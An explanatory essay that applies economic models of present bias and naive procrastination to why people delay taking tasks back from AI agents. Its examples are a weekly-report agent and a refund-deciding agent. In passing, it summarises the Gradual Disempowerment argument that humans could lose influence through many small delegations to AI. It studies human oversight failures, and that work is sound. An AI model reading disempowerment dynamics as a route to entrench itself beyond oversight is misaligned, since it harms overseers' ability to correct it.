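# More options for taking work back from AI, and the procrastination they can cause

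## Taking work back from AI and why people put it off

Taking work back from AI means ending or narrowing an AI's role in a task so that people do the work or make the decisions again. Organisations that give tasks to AI usually keep some power to take them back, often in several forms, and they tend to count that power as a safeguard. It protects them only if somebody uses it, and people often put off things they sincerely intend to do. Behavioural economics, which studies how people depart from textbook rational choice, has a developed theory of such delay.

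For example, a team might have an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, write its weekly status report. Every Friday the agent collects figures from the project tracker, drafts two pages and emails them to the head of the department. This is a standing delegation, meaning that the agent keeps doing the task until someone changes the arrangement. After half a year the team's manager wants the work back. The reports are accurate, but nobody on the team looks closely at the figures any more, and twice she has learned about a slipping deadline from the department head, who had read about it in the agent's report. She has the authority to give the whole report to a colleague, keep the agent for the figures only, or let it draft and have a person decide what goes out. Even the simplest change would take her about ten hours, because she would have to recover access to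 the data, relearn the template and explain the change to the department head, and every Friday she plans to deal with it the following week.

The agent in this case does what people tell it to do, and would stop as soon as the manager asked. Much AI safety work concerns systems that might resist correction, and an agent that accepts every correction removes that danger. But its obedience only helps if someone gives an instruction, and here nobody does. The reports keep going out because continuing requires no decision, while stopping requires ten hours of somebody's time. Stopping may also become harder in the meantime, for instance if the one colleague who used to write the report leaves.

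A single overdue change of this sort does little harm, but many together are a larger worry. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI, without a sudden takeover or any AI seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies serve human interests partly because they cannot run without human labour and thought. States need taxpayers and officials, and firms need workers and customers. As AI replaces these people, that dependence weakens, and votes and purchases have less influence. This can happen even while each AI system meets the goals people set for it. In their account, the main cause is competition, because firms and states that keep people in charge lose ground to those that do not. Procrastination would be a smaller,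 additional cause when people are free to take work back and want to, but still leave it with AI. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), temporary delegation amounts to permanent disempowerment only if people also permanently lose every realistic means of restoring their influence. Ways of taking work back are among those means, and they may not always remain usable.

### Present bias

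Economists usually describe impatience with one number, δ (delta), which shrinks the value of a cost or benefit by the same proportion for every period of delay. A person who discounts in this way may be very impatient, but she keeps to her plans, because the relative weight of two dates is the same no matter when she considers them. Present bias is a different kind of impatience. It gives extra weight to costs and benefits that fall now over all that fall later, whatever the date at which one asks. The standard formula, as Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, sets it out, is:

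U_t = u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + δ³u_{t+3} + …)

Here u_t is the person's well-being in period t, with burdens counted as negative amounts, and U_t is the total she tries to maximize when she decides in period t. β (beta) sets the strength of her present bias. If β is 1, the formula reduces to ordinary discounting. If β is 0.8, she counts everything in the future, whether tomorrow or next year, at four-fifths of its ordinary weight. The economists Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised the formula in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of later ones, and David Laibson applied it to a single person's self-control in the 1990s.

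*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives an everyday example. Someone must do either seven hours of an unpleasant job on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. On 1 February nearly everyone would choose the seven hours, but when 1 April comes, most would put the job off and accept the eight.

The formula reproduces this change of mind. Ordinary discounting hardly matters over two weeks, so δ can be set to 1. In February both dates lie in the future, so β multiplies both costs, and the person prefers seven hours to eight whatever β is. On 1 April the seven hours count in full, while the later eight count as 8β. The person therefore postpones if 8β is less than 7, which happens when β is below 0.875. The example relies on readers recognising the behaviour in themselves. For experimental evidence, O'Donoghue and Rabin cite earlier work by psychologists and economists.

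### What people expect of themselves

Anyone with a β below 1 will be tempted to depart from her own plans, and her behaviour depends heavily on whether she expects this. Economists write β̂ (beta-hat) for the β that a person expects to have in the future. A sophisticated person predicts her own present bias correctly, so her β̂ equals her β. A naive person has present bias today but expects to have none from tomorrow on, so her β̂ is 1. A partially naive person expects some present bias, but too little, so her β̂ lies between her β and 1.

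*Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000; journal version 2001) introduced partial naivety into the theory. Earlier work had assumed that people foresee their future self-control problems either perfectly or not at all, but ordinary behaviour suggests a mixture. Some people join Christmas clubs, savings schemes that lock money away until December, which makes sense only if they distrust their later selves. People also repeatedly fail to give up smoking while predicting that they will have the willpower tomorrow. The naive manager of the reporting team would see no point in binding herself to a date, because she fully expects to act next week anyway.

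### Why next week never comes

The economist George Akerlof experienced this kind of delay himself. According to *Later*, a New Yorker article (Surowiecki, 2010), Akerlof was living in India when he had to post a box of clothes to the United States for a colleague, Joseph Stiglitz, who had left them behind on a visit. He expected the errand to take a whole working day, and he put it off week after week for more than eight months, until shortly before his own return home. *Procrastination and Obedience* (Akerlof, 1991) models repeated decisions of this type, where each one loses only a little but the losses can add up to a great deal. Akerlof argues that people give too much weight to today's effort because it is more vivid. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) pointed out that his model amounts to present bias combined with naive beliefs, and they compared naive with sophisticated people directly.

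In their best-known illustration, a person must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss the film showing that day. The films get better each week, and she values them at 3, 5, 8 and 13. Without present bias, she writes the report on the first Saturday and misses the worst film. If β is one half and she is naive, she compares a loss of 3 that day with a loss of 5 the next week, which feels like 2.5, so she goes to the cinema and plans to write the report the following Saturday. She puts it off again on the second Saturday, when she compares 5 with half of 8, and on the third, when she compares 8 with half of 13. She then has to write the report on the fourth Saturday and misses the best film. A sophisticated person with the same β writes the report on the second Saturday, because she knows that if she puts it off then, she will put it off on the third as well.

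A partially naive person can delay as long as a fully naive one or act sooner than a sophisticated one. Sarver works through the same four Saturdays and finds that a person whose β̂ is 0.625 or more waits until the last one. With a β̂ of 0.62, she writes the report on the first Saturday, a week earlier than the sophisticated person. She foresees that if she waited, she would not write it on the second Saturday and would miss the film worth 8 on the third, so she prefers to miss the first film.

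The manager has no last Saturday by which she must act. She has several ways of taking the report back, but suppose for now that there is only one. It takes her ten hours, and each later week in which people produce the report is worth one hour to her. Her β is 0.8, and ordinary discounting is again too small to matter. Even with her present bias, the job is clearly worth doing, because the benefits, counted at four-fifths of their value, make up for the ten hours in about three months and continue after that.

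If she postpones the job by a week, the ten hours of work feel like eight, two fewer than if she did it today. She also gives up a week's benefit, which feels like 0.8 hours, so waiting a week looks better than acting today. Waiting two weeks also looks better, because the lost benefit feels like 1.6 hours. With a three-week wait, the lost benefit feels like 2.4 hours, which is more than the two she saves, so she would rather do the job now than delay it more than two weeks.

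Suppose she is naive and expects to have no present bias next week. Without that bias, she would gain nothing by waiting and would lose an hour, so she predicts that she will act then. She can easily tolerate a one-week delay, so she waits. The following Friday, the numbers are the same, and she makes the same prediction and waits again. She sincerely plans to act each time, but she is wrong about how she will behave. After a year she has given up about fifty hours of benefit to avoid a ten-hour job.

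A sophisticated manager cannot keep putting it off indefinitely. She knows she will be as reluctant next week as she is now, so she cannot count on acting then, and if she expected never to act, she would act at once. In this example she may delay by a week or two at most.

A small error in self-knowledge is enough to bring back the endless delay. Suppose the manager's true β is 0.8, but she believes it will be 0.9 from next week. She expects that postponing the job will then save her only 1, against 0.9 for each week of lost benefit, so she will tolerate only one week's delay. She therefore thinks that if she does nothing today, the job will still be finished within two weeks, which is acceptable to her now. She waits, and the same reasoning applies every Friday after that. *Choice and Procrastination* gives the general rule that a partially naive person facing one task delays forever if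 she expects her future tolerance for delay to be at least one period shorter than her present tolerance. With the manager's numbers, any β̂ above roughly 0.83 has this effect. O'Donoghue and Rabin also prove that for any degree of naivety, however slight, there is some set of options on which the person never acts, although in any given situation a person close enough to full sophistication does act.

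O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge that endless delay is a feature of their simplified model. They say that outside deadlines would cut the delay short, as would the experience of having broken the same promise many times. But they suspect that people learn slowly from that experience and don't apply the lesson to other situations. A standing delegation often lacks a deadline too, since the reports go out on time whether or not the manager ever acts.

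### Other reasons for leaving work with AI

To procrastinate ordinarily means to put something off until tomorrow or from day to day, usually something burdensome (Ainslie 2008, *Procrastination*, drawing on a dictionary). In O'Donoghue and Rabin's 2001 model, the word has a narrower meaning. A person procrastinates if she never completes any option although at least one is worth doing even by her present-biased standard. Many standing delegations that nobody ends fall outside this definition.

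Often people do not want the work back. If the agent's reports were good and changing the arrangement saved the manager only a few minutes a week, she might never make up the ten hours the change took, and leaving things alone would be reasonable. An outsider may still think she undervalues human control, but that is a disagreement about what the work is worth, and correcting her present bias would not settle it.

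She may also have a good reason to wait. If a new colleague starts in March and could take over the report in two hours instead of ten, even a manager with no present bias would wait until March. *Procrastination and Impatience* notes that some economists distinguish delay, which a person plans and correctly foresees, from procrastination, which is unplanned and comes from wrong beliefs about what she will do later. The two look the same from outside until March, when the colleague arrives and the manager either hands over the report or puts it off again.

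Forgetting is harder to separate because it can combine with present bias. *On the Interaction of Memory and Procrastination* (Ericson, 2017) models people who may forget a task or procrastinate on it. In that model, a researcher who assumes perfect memory will misjudge how strong their present bias is. A reminder helps someone who has forgotten, but naive people also put off setting up reminders, so they may forget a task because they postponed setting a reminder for it. The manager's case is unusually clear because the agent's report reaches her inbox every Friday and reminds her of what she has not done.

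The manager can choose among several ways to take the work back. An extra option cannot hurt a person who keeps to her plans, because she can ignore it. But the manager does not keep to hers, which raises the question of whether having more options shortens or lengthens her delay.

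## How a better option can lead a person to do nothing

Having more options can shorten a person's delay or make it endless. O'Donoghue and Rabin showed in their 2001 article how the endless delay happens. A person who would have made a modest improvement at once gets the option of a better one that takes more work. She drops the modest improvement because she now plans to make the better one, but she keeps putting that off and ends up with neither. Their motto is Voltaire's line that the better is the enemy of the good, though they note that he meant something closer to leaving alone what is not broken.

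### The menu model

In earlier models of procrastination, a person had one task and chose only when to do it. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, she also chooses which task to do. In every period, she faces the same menu of tasks and either completes one or does nothing.

An option takes her effort c once, in the period when she completes it, and brings her relief v in every later period, forever. She can complete at most one option, and only once, so the model leaves out doing a small job now and a bigger one later, although real people often could. Both c and v measure effort and relief as she feels them, which may differ from sums of money. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, trace that distinction to the economist Frank Ramsey in 1928.

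Under ordinary discounting, a benefit of v in every period from the next one onward adds up to δv/(1−δ) today. Present bias multiplies that sum by β, while a cost that falls today counts in full:

value of acting now = βδv/(1−δ) − c

If she plans to act next period instead, the cost lies in the future too. β then shrinks both cost and benefit, and everything happens one period later:

value of acting next period = βδ × [δv/(1−δ) − c]

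She prefers to act now if the value of acting now is at least as large. When one value is subtracted from the other, the two streams of benefits cancel except for a single period's worth, and the condition becomes:

βδv ≥ (1−βδ)c, or equivalently v/c ≥ (1−βδ)/(βδ)

The left side of the first inequality is the one period of benefit that she loses by waiting. The right side is the effort that waiting seems to save her, because the same job feels smaller when it is a period away.

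A fully naive person with one option uses exactly this test, because she expects to do any worthwhile job next period if she waits now. She acts at once if v/c reaches the threshold; otherwise she waits every period and never acts.

When she has several options, she uses one standard to choose among them and another to decide when to act. She plans to do the option whose total future benefits most exceed the effort it takes. When she does it depends mainly on how that effort compares with the benefit she would lose by waiting one period. An option can therefore be by far the best available, and she may still always put it off until next week.

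### An example with two options

Every change to the weekly status report was laborious, so this section uses a different example of delegation. A shop has an AI agent that decides customers' refund claims and writes to them with the result. The head of customer service wants people involved again. Option A is to take back the final check, so that a colleague approves each decision before it goes out. Arranging this would take him one hour, and he thinks it would be worth three hours a week to him, mainly because he would deal with fewer angry customers. Option B is to take back the whole job. He would have to find and train staff and write new procedures, which would take sixty hours. He thinks Option B would be worth ten hours a week to him.

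Suppose he is fully naive, with a β of 0.7 and a δ of 0.99 a week. Then βδ is 0.693, and the threshold for v/c is 0.307/0.693, or 0.443.

| Option | Cost c, once | Benefit v, each week | v/c | Value if he does it now | Value if he does it next week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: take back the final check | 1 | 3 | 3 | 206.9 | 205.1 |
| B: take back the whole job | 60 | 10 | 0.167 | 633.0 | 644.5 |

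If A were his only option, he would do it at once, because putting it off would save him about 0.3 hours of felt effort but lose him about 2.1 hours of benefit.

Now he also has option B. If he had to act today, he would choose B over A, because B is worth about three times as much to him. But doing B next week looks even better. Sixty hours of work feel like about 18 hours more if he does them today instead of next week, while a week without the benefit feels like a loss of only about seven hours. So he plans B for next week and leaves the agent as it is. The following week he makes the same comparison and postpones B again. After a year, nobody checks the refunds, although one hour of work would have put a person in charge of the final decision.

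The person correctly ranks B above A, but he wrongly believes that he will do B next week. As long as he believes this, A looks like a poor substitute.

A sophisticated manager with the same β and δ would accept a two-week delay, because doing B in two weeks is worth 638.0 to him now, while doing it today is worth 633. He would not accept a three-week delay, which would lower the value to 631.7. Like a sophisticated manager of the reporting team, he therefore cannot delay indefinitely, and he finishes B by the third week at the latest. The model does not determine in which of the three weeks he does it.

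A naive manager with a milder present bias would also be safe. If his β is above about 0.87, B's v/c of 0.167 reaches the threshold, so he does B at once and is better off for having had the option. Whether B hurts him therefore depends on how strong his present bias is, which has to be measured.

The example also depends on every week being alike. If B took only 48 hours in an unusually quiet week, and he expected it to take 60 again the week after, he would do it that week. In practice the time needed varies, so delays of this kind should often be long but not endless.

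#### How much the delay costs him

Someone with present bias wants different things at different times, so it is not obvious which of his preferences should determine whether he is worse off. O'Donoghue and Rabin use two standards. Under one, a person is worse off if there was another course that he would never rank lower than the one he took, at any date, and would sometimes rank higher. The refund manager is worse off by this standard, because in every week he would prefer having done B in the first week to never doing anything.

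The other standard ignores β, applies only ordinary discounting, and measures the loss as a multiple of the cost of the best option. Giving in to self-indulgence once can cause a loss of at most (1−β)/β on this measure, which is 0.43 for him. By never acting, he loses 930 hours of discounted benefit, more than fifteen times the cost of B. Having more options never causes a fully sophisticated person a loss that large, but a naive person's loss has no upper limit, however well off she was with the original menu.

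An observer could easily misread his inaction. If he had no present bias and still refused even A, he would have to care almost nothing about the weeks ahead or think human checking worthless. But if he has present bias and is naive about it, he may want the work back very much and still do nothing. O'Donoghue and Rabin propose, half in jest, a "Strong Axiom of Revealed Procrastination": when somebody never does the one task she is considering, we learn little about whether she wants to do it, and when she has several tasks to choose from and does none, we learn even less.

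### What an added option can and cannot do

Economists usually assume that a person given an extra option will either take it or stick with her earlier choice. The refund manager breaks this rule. He chose A over doing nothing until B became available, and now he does nothing. He intends to take B, which the rule allows, but he fails to carry out his plan.

O'Donoghue and Rabin's Proposition 5 gives the general result for a person who completes an option from her current menu. If she is fully sophisticated, adding options cannot make her procrastinate, no matter how many are added or what kind they are. If she is naive to any degree, there is some option that would stop her from ever completing anything if it were added to the menu.

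A sophisticated person acts whenever the menu contains an option worth doing by her present-biased standard. A larger menu still contains that option, so she still acts.

For the naive person, the proof shows how to build the harmful option. It must be attractive enough to replace her current plan, but take so much work relative to its benefit per period that she always puts it off. With the refund manager's β and δ, an option replaces A if each hour of work beyond what A takes adds more than about 0.0144 hours to the weekly benefit. He puts the option off if v/c, its weekly benefit per hour of work, is below 0.443. An option that takes sixty hours meets both conditions if its benefit is between about 3.9 and 26.6 hours a week, and B, at ten, is well inside that range.

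Some options just below that range also lead him to do nothing. One example is a sixty-hour option worth 3.7 hours a week. If he had to act today, he would choose A, which he values at 206.9, over this option, which he values at 196.4. But the sixty hours seem much less of a burden when they are in the future, so he values doing the option next week at 212.3. He therefore passes up A and plans to do this option later, though he would reject it on any day he had to carry it out.

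The proposition shows that an added option can do harm, but not how often it does. In the proof, O'Donoghue and Rabin can pick any cost and any benefit they need. A real employer or software supplier adds whatever options it happens to have, and many of them will fall outside the harmful range. For example, if the refund manager could choose a sixty-hour option worth only two hours a week, he would ignore it and do A.

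Adding an option can also help. Suppose that the manager has only A, and then can also take back all claims above a certain amount, which requires five hours and is worth six hours a week. He does that at once instead of A and is better off. Or suppose that adding B has already led him to put off both A and B, and an outside firm then offers to do most of the recruiting and training, so that he can take back the whole job for twenty hours of his own time instead of sixty. The v/c of this new option is 0.5, above the threshold. He values doing it today at 673.0 and doing it next week at 672.2, so he does it today.

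The harmful option need not be much better than the one it replaces. *Behavioral Economics* (Bushong, 2025), a set of lecture slides, describes a person with an annoyance in her word processor. A quick fix takes one minute and saves nine and a half minutes every day, while a full fix takes two hours and saves ten minutes every day. Her β is 0.9 and her δ is 0.999 a day. If only the quick fix is available, she does it immediately, because doing it today is worth 8,540 minutes to her and doing it tomorrow is worth 8,532. If the full fix is also available, she prefers it, but doing it today is worth 8,871 minutes to her and doing it tomorrow is worth 8,874. She therefore keeps postponing the full fix, never does the quick one, and continues to lose ten minutes a day.

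The margin in that case is only three minutes in almost nine thousand, and on a slightly easier day she would do the full fix. But her present bias is also mild, so the example shows that procrastination doesn't require a strong bias if the better option takes long enough compared with what it saves in a day.

*Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014), a later computer science paper, supports the broader point with a different model. It treats a project as a map of steps, each requiring some effort, and follows a naive person who chooses her route again after every step. In one example, her β is one half and she has three routes to the goal. The first has steps of 16, 2 and 2 units of effort, for a total of 20. The other two start with a step of 8, after which she can finish with two more steps of 8, for a total of 24, or with steps of 2 and 16, for a total of 26.

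She counts later steps at half their cost, so the route that totals 24 looks best at the start, at 16 against 17 and 18. After the first step, the two remaining steps of 8 feel like 12, while a step of 2 followed by one of 16 feels like 10, so she changes course and her total comes to 26. If someone had blocked that first step, her total would have been 20. Blocking a route could never help a person without present bias, who would have taken the route with the lowest total anyway.

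Kleinberg and Oren also find that removing options can go too far. Getting a person to follow a particular route can require leaving in some steps that are not part of it. She may keep going because she expects to take an easier way later, even if she never takes it. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026), a paper in the same line of research, considers a planner who can remove distracting tasks or add helpful shortcuts. The outside firm's offer to the refund manager is a shortcut of this sort.

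### How little naivety is enough

So far the refund manager has been fully naive, but a much smaller error would also keep him from acting, as it did the manager of the reporting team. With his true β of 0.7, he is willing to wait up to two weeks for B. If he expects his β to be 0.77 from next week, he predicts that he will then be willing to wait only one week, so he keeps putting B off indefinitely. The same happens with any β̂ above about 0.76, but with a β̂ of 0.75, he does B.

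A single option is worth doing, by the person's present-biased standard, if v/c is above (1−δ)/(βδ), but she is certain to procrastinate if v/c is also below (1−βδ/β̂)/(βδ). With a β of 0.7 and a δ of 0.99, the lower limit is 0.014. The upper limit is 0.443 for a fully naive person, 0.193 for someone who expects a β of 0.8, and 0.035 for someone who expects 0.71. The range between the limits narrows as self-knowledge improves, but it closes only when β̂ equals β.

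That is why even slight naivety can cause endless delay on some menu (O'Donoghue and Rabin's Proposition 2). Suppose a person's β is 0.7 but she expects it to be 0.71, and she is offered a job that takes fifty hours and brings a benefit worth one hour a week. She is willing to wait 57 weeks for it. She predicts that in future she will be willing to wait only 53, so she is confident that the job will be finished within 54 weeks. Because she finds that delay acceptable, she keeps putting the job off and never does it.

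Proposition 1 holds the menu fixed and varies how naive the person is. If no option is worth doing by her present-biased standard, she does nothing, whatever she believes about herself. If some option is worth doing, she may complete one however naive she is. Otherwise, except at some exact parameter values, she acts when β̂ is below one threshold and never acts when it is above a second threshold, which is equal to or higher than the first. Between the two thresholds, her behaviour can switch back and forth, because a small change in what she expects of herself can change which option she plans to do.

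Sarver relates these results mathematically: as β̂ approaches β, behaviour converges to that of a sophisticated person in each decision problem taken separately, but not uniformly across all problems. So a person who knows herself fairly well is safe with most of the arrangements she meets only if they happen to fall outside the range that still causes her trouble, and nobody can tell from her self-knowledge alone whether they do. O'Donoghue and Rabin concluded that economists who assume complete sophistication may go wrong even if people are mostly sophisticated.

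In the model, a person's only error is in β̂, her belief about her future present bias. She is certain of that belief, and she knows the cost and benefit of every option exactly. O'Donoghue and Rabin doubt that uncertainty about her bias would matter much, so long as she underestimated it on average. But people may also misjudge their own delays because they are overconfident about the effort required or have limited memory. Ericson and Laibson list as an open question how much of the error comes from these causes and how much from naivety about present bias. A manager who keeps planning to take back the whole job may simply believe that the work will be lighter next month.

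### Why higher stakes can make the delay worse

When people have only one option, they broadly do put off trivial jobs and get on with important ones. By Proposition 6, a fully naive person acts on a single option exactly when v/c is at least (1−βδ)/(βδ). A larger benefit raises v/c, and greater patience, meaning a higher δ, lowers the threshold, so either change can turn delay into action but not the reverse. A partially naive person also acts if v/c reaches that threshold, but below it there is a range in which whether she acts can flip back and forth as the stakes rise. If her β is 0.7, her δ is 0.99 and she expects a β of 0.8, that range runs from 0.193 to 0.443.

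Even with one option, greater patience may not be enough to make a person act. As δ approaches 1, the threshold for v/c falls only to (1−β)/β, which is 0.43 when β is 0.7. B's v/c is 0.167, so the naive refund manager would put B off however much he cared about the distant future.

When there are several options, higher stakes also make the more laborious ones more attractive, so the person plans something more ambitious, which she is more likely to put off. O'Donoghue and Rabin show this with a fully naive person who has a β of 0.6 and chooses between two options. One takes no effort and brings a benefit of 11 in every later period. The other takes 40 units of effort and brings 20 in every later period.

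| Case | Free option now | Costly option now | Best plan for next period | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.8, benefits 11 and 20 | 26.4 | 8 | 21.1 (free option) | Free option at once |
| δ = 0.9, benefits 11 and 20 | 59.4 | 68 | 75.6 (costly option) | Nothing, ever |
| δ = 0.8, benefits 22 and 40 | 52.8 | 56 | 57.6 (costly option) | Nothing, ever |
| δ = 0.8, benefits 44 and 80 | 105.6 | 152 | 134.4 (costly option) | Costly option at once |

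At the lowest stakes, she takes the free option immediately. If she becomes more patient, or if the benefits of both options double, she plans to do the costly option instead but never does it. She also goes without the free option, even though it has become worth more to her. If both benefits double again, she would lose so much by waiting a single period that she does the costly option immediately.

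Neither option causes this pattern by itself. She would always take the effortless option at once if it were the only one, and if she had only the option that takes effort, higher benefits could only move her from delay to action. O'Donoghue and Rabin stress that the effect requires present bias, naivety and a choice of options together. If any of the three is missing, higher stakes make action more likely.

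Bushong gets the same reversal when the two word-processor fixes save time on only one day in ten. To the naive person, the full fix is then worth 779 minutes if she does it today and 790 if she waits until tomorrow, while the quick fix is worth 853 today. She does the quick fix immediately, whereas she did nothing when the fixes would save her time every day.

How far this can go depends on whether there is a limit to what effort can achieve. Some menus have a top option, which brings the largest available benefit at the lowest cost of getting it. On the refund manager's menu, B is the top option. Proposition 7 implies that once the stakes are high enough, a person with such a menu plans to do the top option and from then on behaves as if it were the only one. If the benefits keep rising, she will eventually do it. If the benefits of A and B tripled, B would be worth thirty hours a week,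 its v/c would be 0.5, and the manager would do it this week. Greater patience ends the delay only if the top option's v/c is already high enough, as the case of B alone showed.

If more effort always achieves a little more, no option achieves the most. Proposition 8 covers menus of this kind where the benefit becomes negligible compared with the effort as the effort grows. On such a menu, anyone who is at all naive procrastinates if she is patient enough. The more she cares about the future, the more it seems worth perfecting the job, and the larger the job she plans.

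For example, suppose c hours of work on a task bring a benefit of 10 × ln(c + 1) in every later period. A naive person with a β of 0.7 is deciding whether to do the task today. If her δ is 0.8, the best job for her to do today takes 27 hours, and she does it. If her δ is 0.95, the best job for today takes 132 hours, but each period she plans to do a more thorough job of 189 hours in the next one, so she never starts.

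When the benefits of all options rise in proportion and the person's patience stays the same, procrastination on menus without a top option can either increase or decrease. O'Donoghue and Rabin report finding no useful general rule.

They do find that adding the same amount to the benefit of every option always ends procrastination if the amount is large enough. Suppose a regulator charged the shop a weekly penalty for refund decisions that no person had checked, and the penalty was as bad for the manager as seventeen hours of work. Both A and B would avoid the penalty, so each would become more valuable by seventeen hours a week. B's advantage over A would stay the same, so he would still plan a job of the same size. But each week of delay would now be much worse for him, so he would do B at once.

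The manager's other work also matters. O'Donoghue and Rabin conjecture that busy people may procrastinate less, provided that they have to do their projects one at a time. If the manager had a second project planned for next week, putting off B would mean delaying that project too, or delaying B for longer than a week, so postponing B would seem worse. A more enjoyable alternative can have the opposite effect. In their example, a person chooses every day between doing her tax return and playing tennis. The more she likes tennis, the more she gives up by doing her taxes today, and the longer she puts them off. If she also has a workbench to paint, an afternoon of tennis delays both chores, and she may do her taxes sooner.

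O'Donoghue and Rabin's main practical example concerns savings. A person has $10,000 set aside for her retirement in thirty years, in a current account that pays 1 percent interest. She knows of an account that pays 6 percent and could easily move the money there. Over thirty years, $10,000 grows to about $13,500 at 1 percent and to about $57,400 at 6 percent. If the 6 percent account were the only alternative, she might well move the money, though they do not rule out that she would put it off.

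But because retirement matters so much, she may decide to look for the best account, which would pay, say, 6.2 percent and give her about $60,800 after thirty years. The search would add about $3,300 to the roughly $44,000 she could gain from the easy transfer. It takes effort, and each week of delay loses her little money, so she keeps planning to search soon and leaves the money at 1 percent. O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that this can go on for years. With only $1,000 to invest, the same person might not think a search worth the trouble, and would move the money to the 6 percent account straight away.

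## Taking work back in part or in stages

Outside the menu model, people can often do a small job now and a bigger one later. The head of customer service could take back the final check on refunds this week (option A) and the whole job later (option B). At the end of *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin consider projects that allow a quick fix first and a proper job afterwards. Based on what they call preliminary analysis, they expect this choice to make people more likely to do something but less likely to finish. For example, someone with a leaking roof can cover it with a tarpaulin in half an hour. Once the rain stays out, another week without a proper repair does little harm, so she is more likely to keep putting it off.

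### A quick fix first

O'Donoghue and Rabin offer this only as a conjecture, but the refund example produces both effects. Suppose A still takes one hour and brings three hours a week. B takes sixty hours, whether or not A is in place, and brings ten hours a week. B replaces A, so doing B after A adds only seven hours a week. The manager is fully naive and his δ is 0.99, as before. The table shows what three plans are worth to him today, for two strengths of present bias.

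| Plan | β = 0.7 | β = 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| B now | 633.0 | 811.2 |
| Nothing now, B next week | 644.5 | 810.2 |
| A now, B next week | 645.6 | 811.8 |

With a β of 0.7, he did nothing when he could complete only one option, but now he does A. He expects to use A for just one week before B replaces it, but that week's benefit feels worth 2.1 hours to him, and A takes only one hour.

The following week he decides about B alone. Putting off sixty hours of work still saves him about 18 hours of felt effort, while a week's delay now loses him 4.9 hours instead of 6.9, so he postpones B that week and every week after. He is still far better off than before, because under ordinary discounting alone, keeping A for good is worth 296 hours to him, compared with zero for doing nothing.

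With a β of 0.88, he would have done B at once if he could complete only one option. When he can do both, he puts B off for a week, because he values doing A now and B next week at 811.8 hours, and doing B at once at 811.2. A week later, B's extra benefit is 7/60, or 0.117 hours a week for each hour of work, which is below his threshold of 0.148, so he never does B. Under ordinary discounting, he ends up with 296 hours instead of the 930 that doing B at once would have been worth, a loss of more than ten times the effort B takes.

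With these numbers, the harm falls on few people, because only a naive manager with a β between about 0.87 and 0.89 gives up B for A. If his β is higher, he does B straight away, and if it is lower, down to about 0.34, he does the quick fix when he would otherwise have done nothing.

However, a quick fix has this effect only if it takes very little time. If A took three hours instead of one, the manager with a β of 0.7 would skip it, because he is confident that B is only a week away and one week of A's benefit feels like only 2.1 hours. He would have done A immediately if it had been his only option. Someone who expected B to take another month would count four weeks of benefit from A and would do it. O'Donoghue and Rabin avoid this difficulty in their savings example by assuming that the first transfer, from the current account to the 6 percent account, takes the saver no effort.

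The quick fix can also make later help less effective. Before A was in place, the manager would have done B if an outside firm had offered to cut it to twenty hours of his time. With A in place and a β of 0.7, those twenty hours would save him only seven more hours a week, and he would put off even the shorter job. He would do B only if it took less than sixteen hours.

Whether a permanent quick fix is good enough depends on what it leaves undone and what the person would have done without it. The saver who stops at 6 percent gets more than nine-tenths of what the 6.2 percent account would have gained her. The refund manager who stops at A gets three of a possible ten hours a week. If A had brought nine hours a week, nearly every present-biased manager would have stopped there, including many who would otherwise have done B at once. But each would have lost only 40 hours in the long run instead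 of 634.

### Projects that bring nothing until they are finished

Option A is useful by itself, but other first steps achieve nothing until somebody completes the rest. *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) studies a two-stage project whose benefit of v per period begins only after the second stage. A person can fail to start such a project, or can start it intending to finish and then put off the second stage forever.

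A fully naive person applies the same test to each stage as to a single option. If ordinary discounting is too small to matter, she completes a stage only if its effort is below βv/(1−β). For the refund manager, with a β of 0.7 and a benefit (v) of ten hours a week, the limit is 23.3 hours.

Suppose A is not available, B's sixty hours are spent first training staff and then writing procedures, and the agent decides every claim until both are done. If the training takes twenty hours and the procedures forty, he trains the staff but never writes the procedures, so he spends twenty hours and takes nothing back. If the training takes forty hours and the procedures twenty, or if each takes thirty, he never starts. But if he could divide the work into three stages of twenty hours, he would finish in three weeks.

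For a given total amount of work, a naive person is most likely to finish when the stages are equal, because she procrastinates on the stage that takes the most effort. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe an extreme case in which a project requires 8 units of effort on each of a thousand days and 16 units on one other day. If the hard day comes last, a naive person may work all thousand easier days and never finish.

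People who can arrange the work themselves tend to choose a bad order. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a job takes twelve hours over two days, with at most eight hours on either day. A naive person plans four hours for the first day and eight for the second, because she prefers to leave as much as possible for later. Suppose that her β is 0.7 and the finished job would be worth three hours a day to her. She will then keep putting off any day's work longer than seven hours. She would have finished the job if it had been split into two days of six hours, but under her own plan she works the first four hours and never does the rest.

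In the menu model, an added option could either cause procrastination or cure it, but the freedom to divide up a fixed amount of work makes a fully naive person more likely to start and less likely to finish. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that a firm might therefore do better to impose almost any schedule than to let employees choose. Their result assumes that people achieve as much per hour on long days as on short ones. If they achieve less per hour on long days, they plan to divide the work more evenly, and the freedom to choose can help them finish.

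Being partly aware of one's own tendency to procrastinate can be worse than being unaware of it. A fully naive person may put off the first stage of a project forever, and so waste no effort. A partly aware person may know herself well enough to complete the first stage but then never complete the second, which wastes the work she has done. A fully sophisticated person, who correctly predicts her own procrastination, either finishes a project or never begins it.

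The work already done may also decay. If the staff forget their training unless the new procedures follow immediately, then putting off the procedures means training them again. This can help, because the manager loses more by delaying. The manager who had trained his staff for twenty hours would now spend the forty hours needed to write the procedures, since a week's delay would mean another twenty hours of training and the loss of two weeks of benefit. But if the procedures took a hundred hours, he would still put them off. He would keep training the staff and then delaying the procedures, always expecting to finish the next time.

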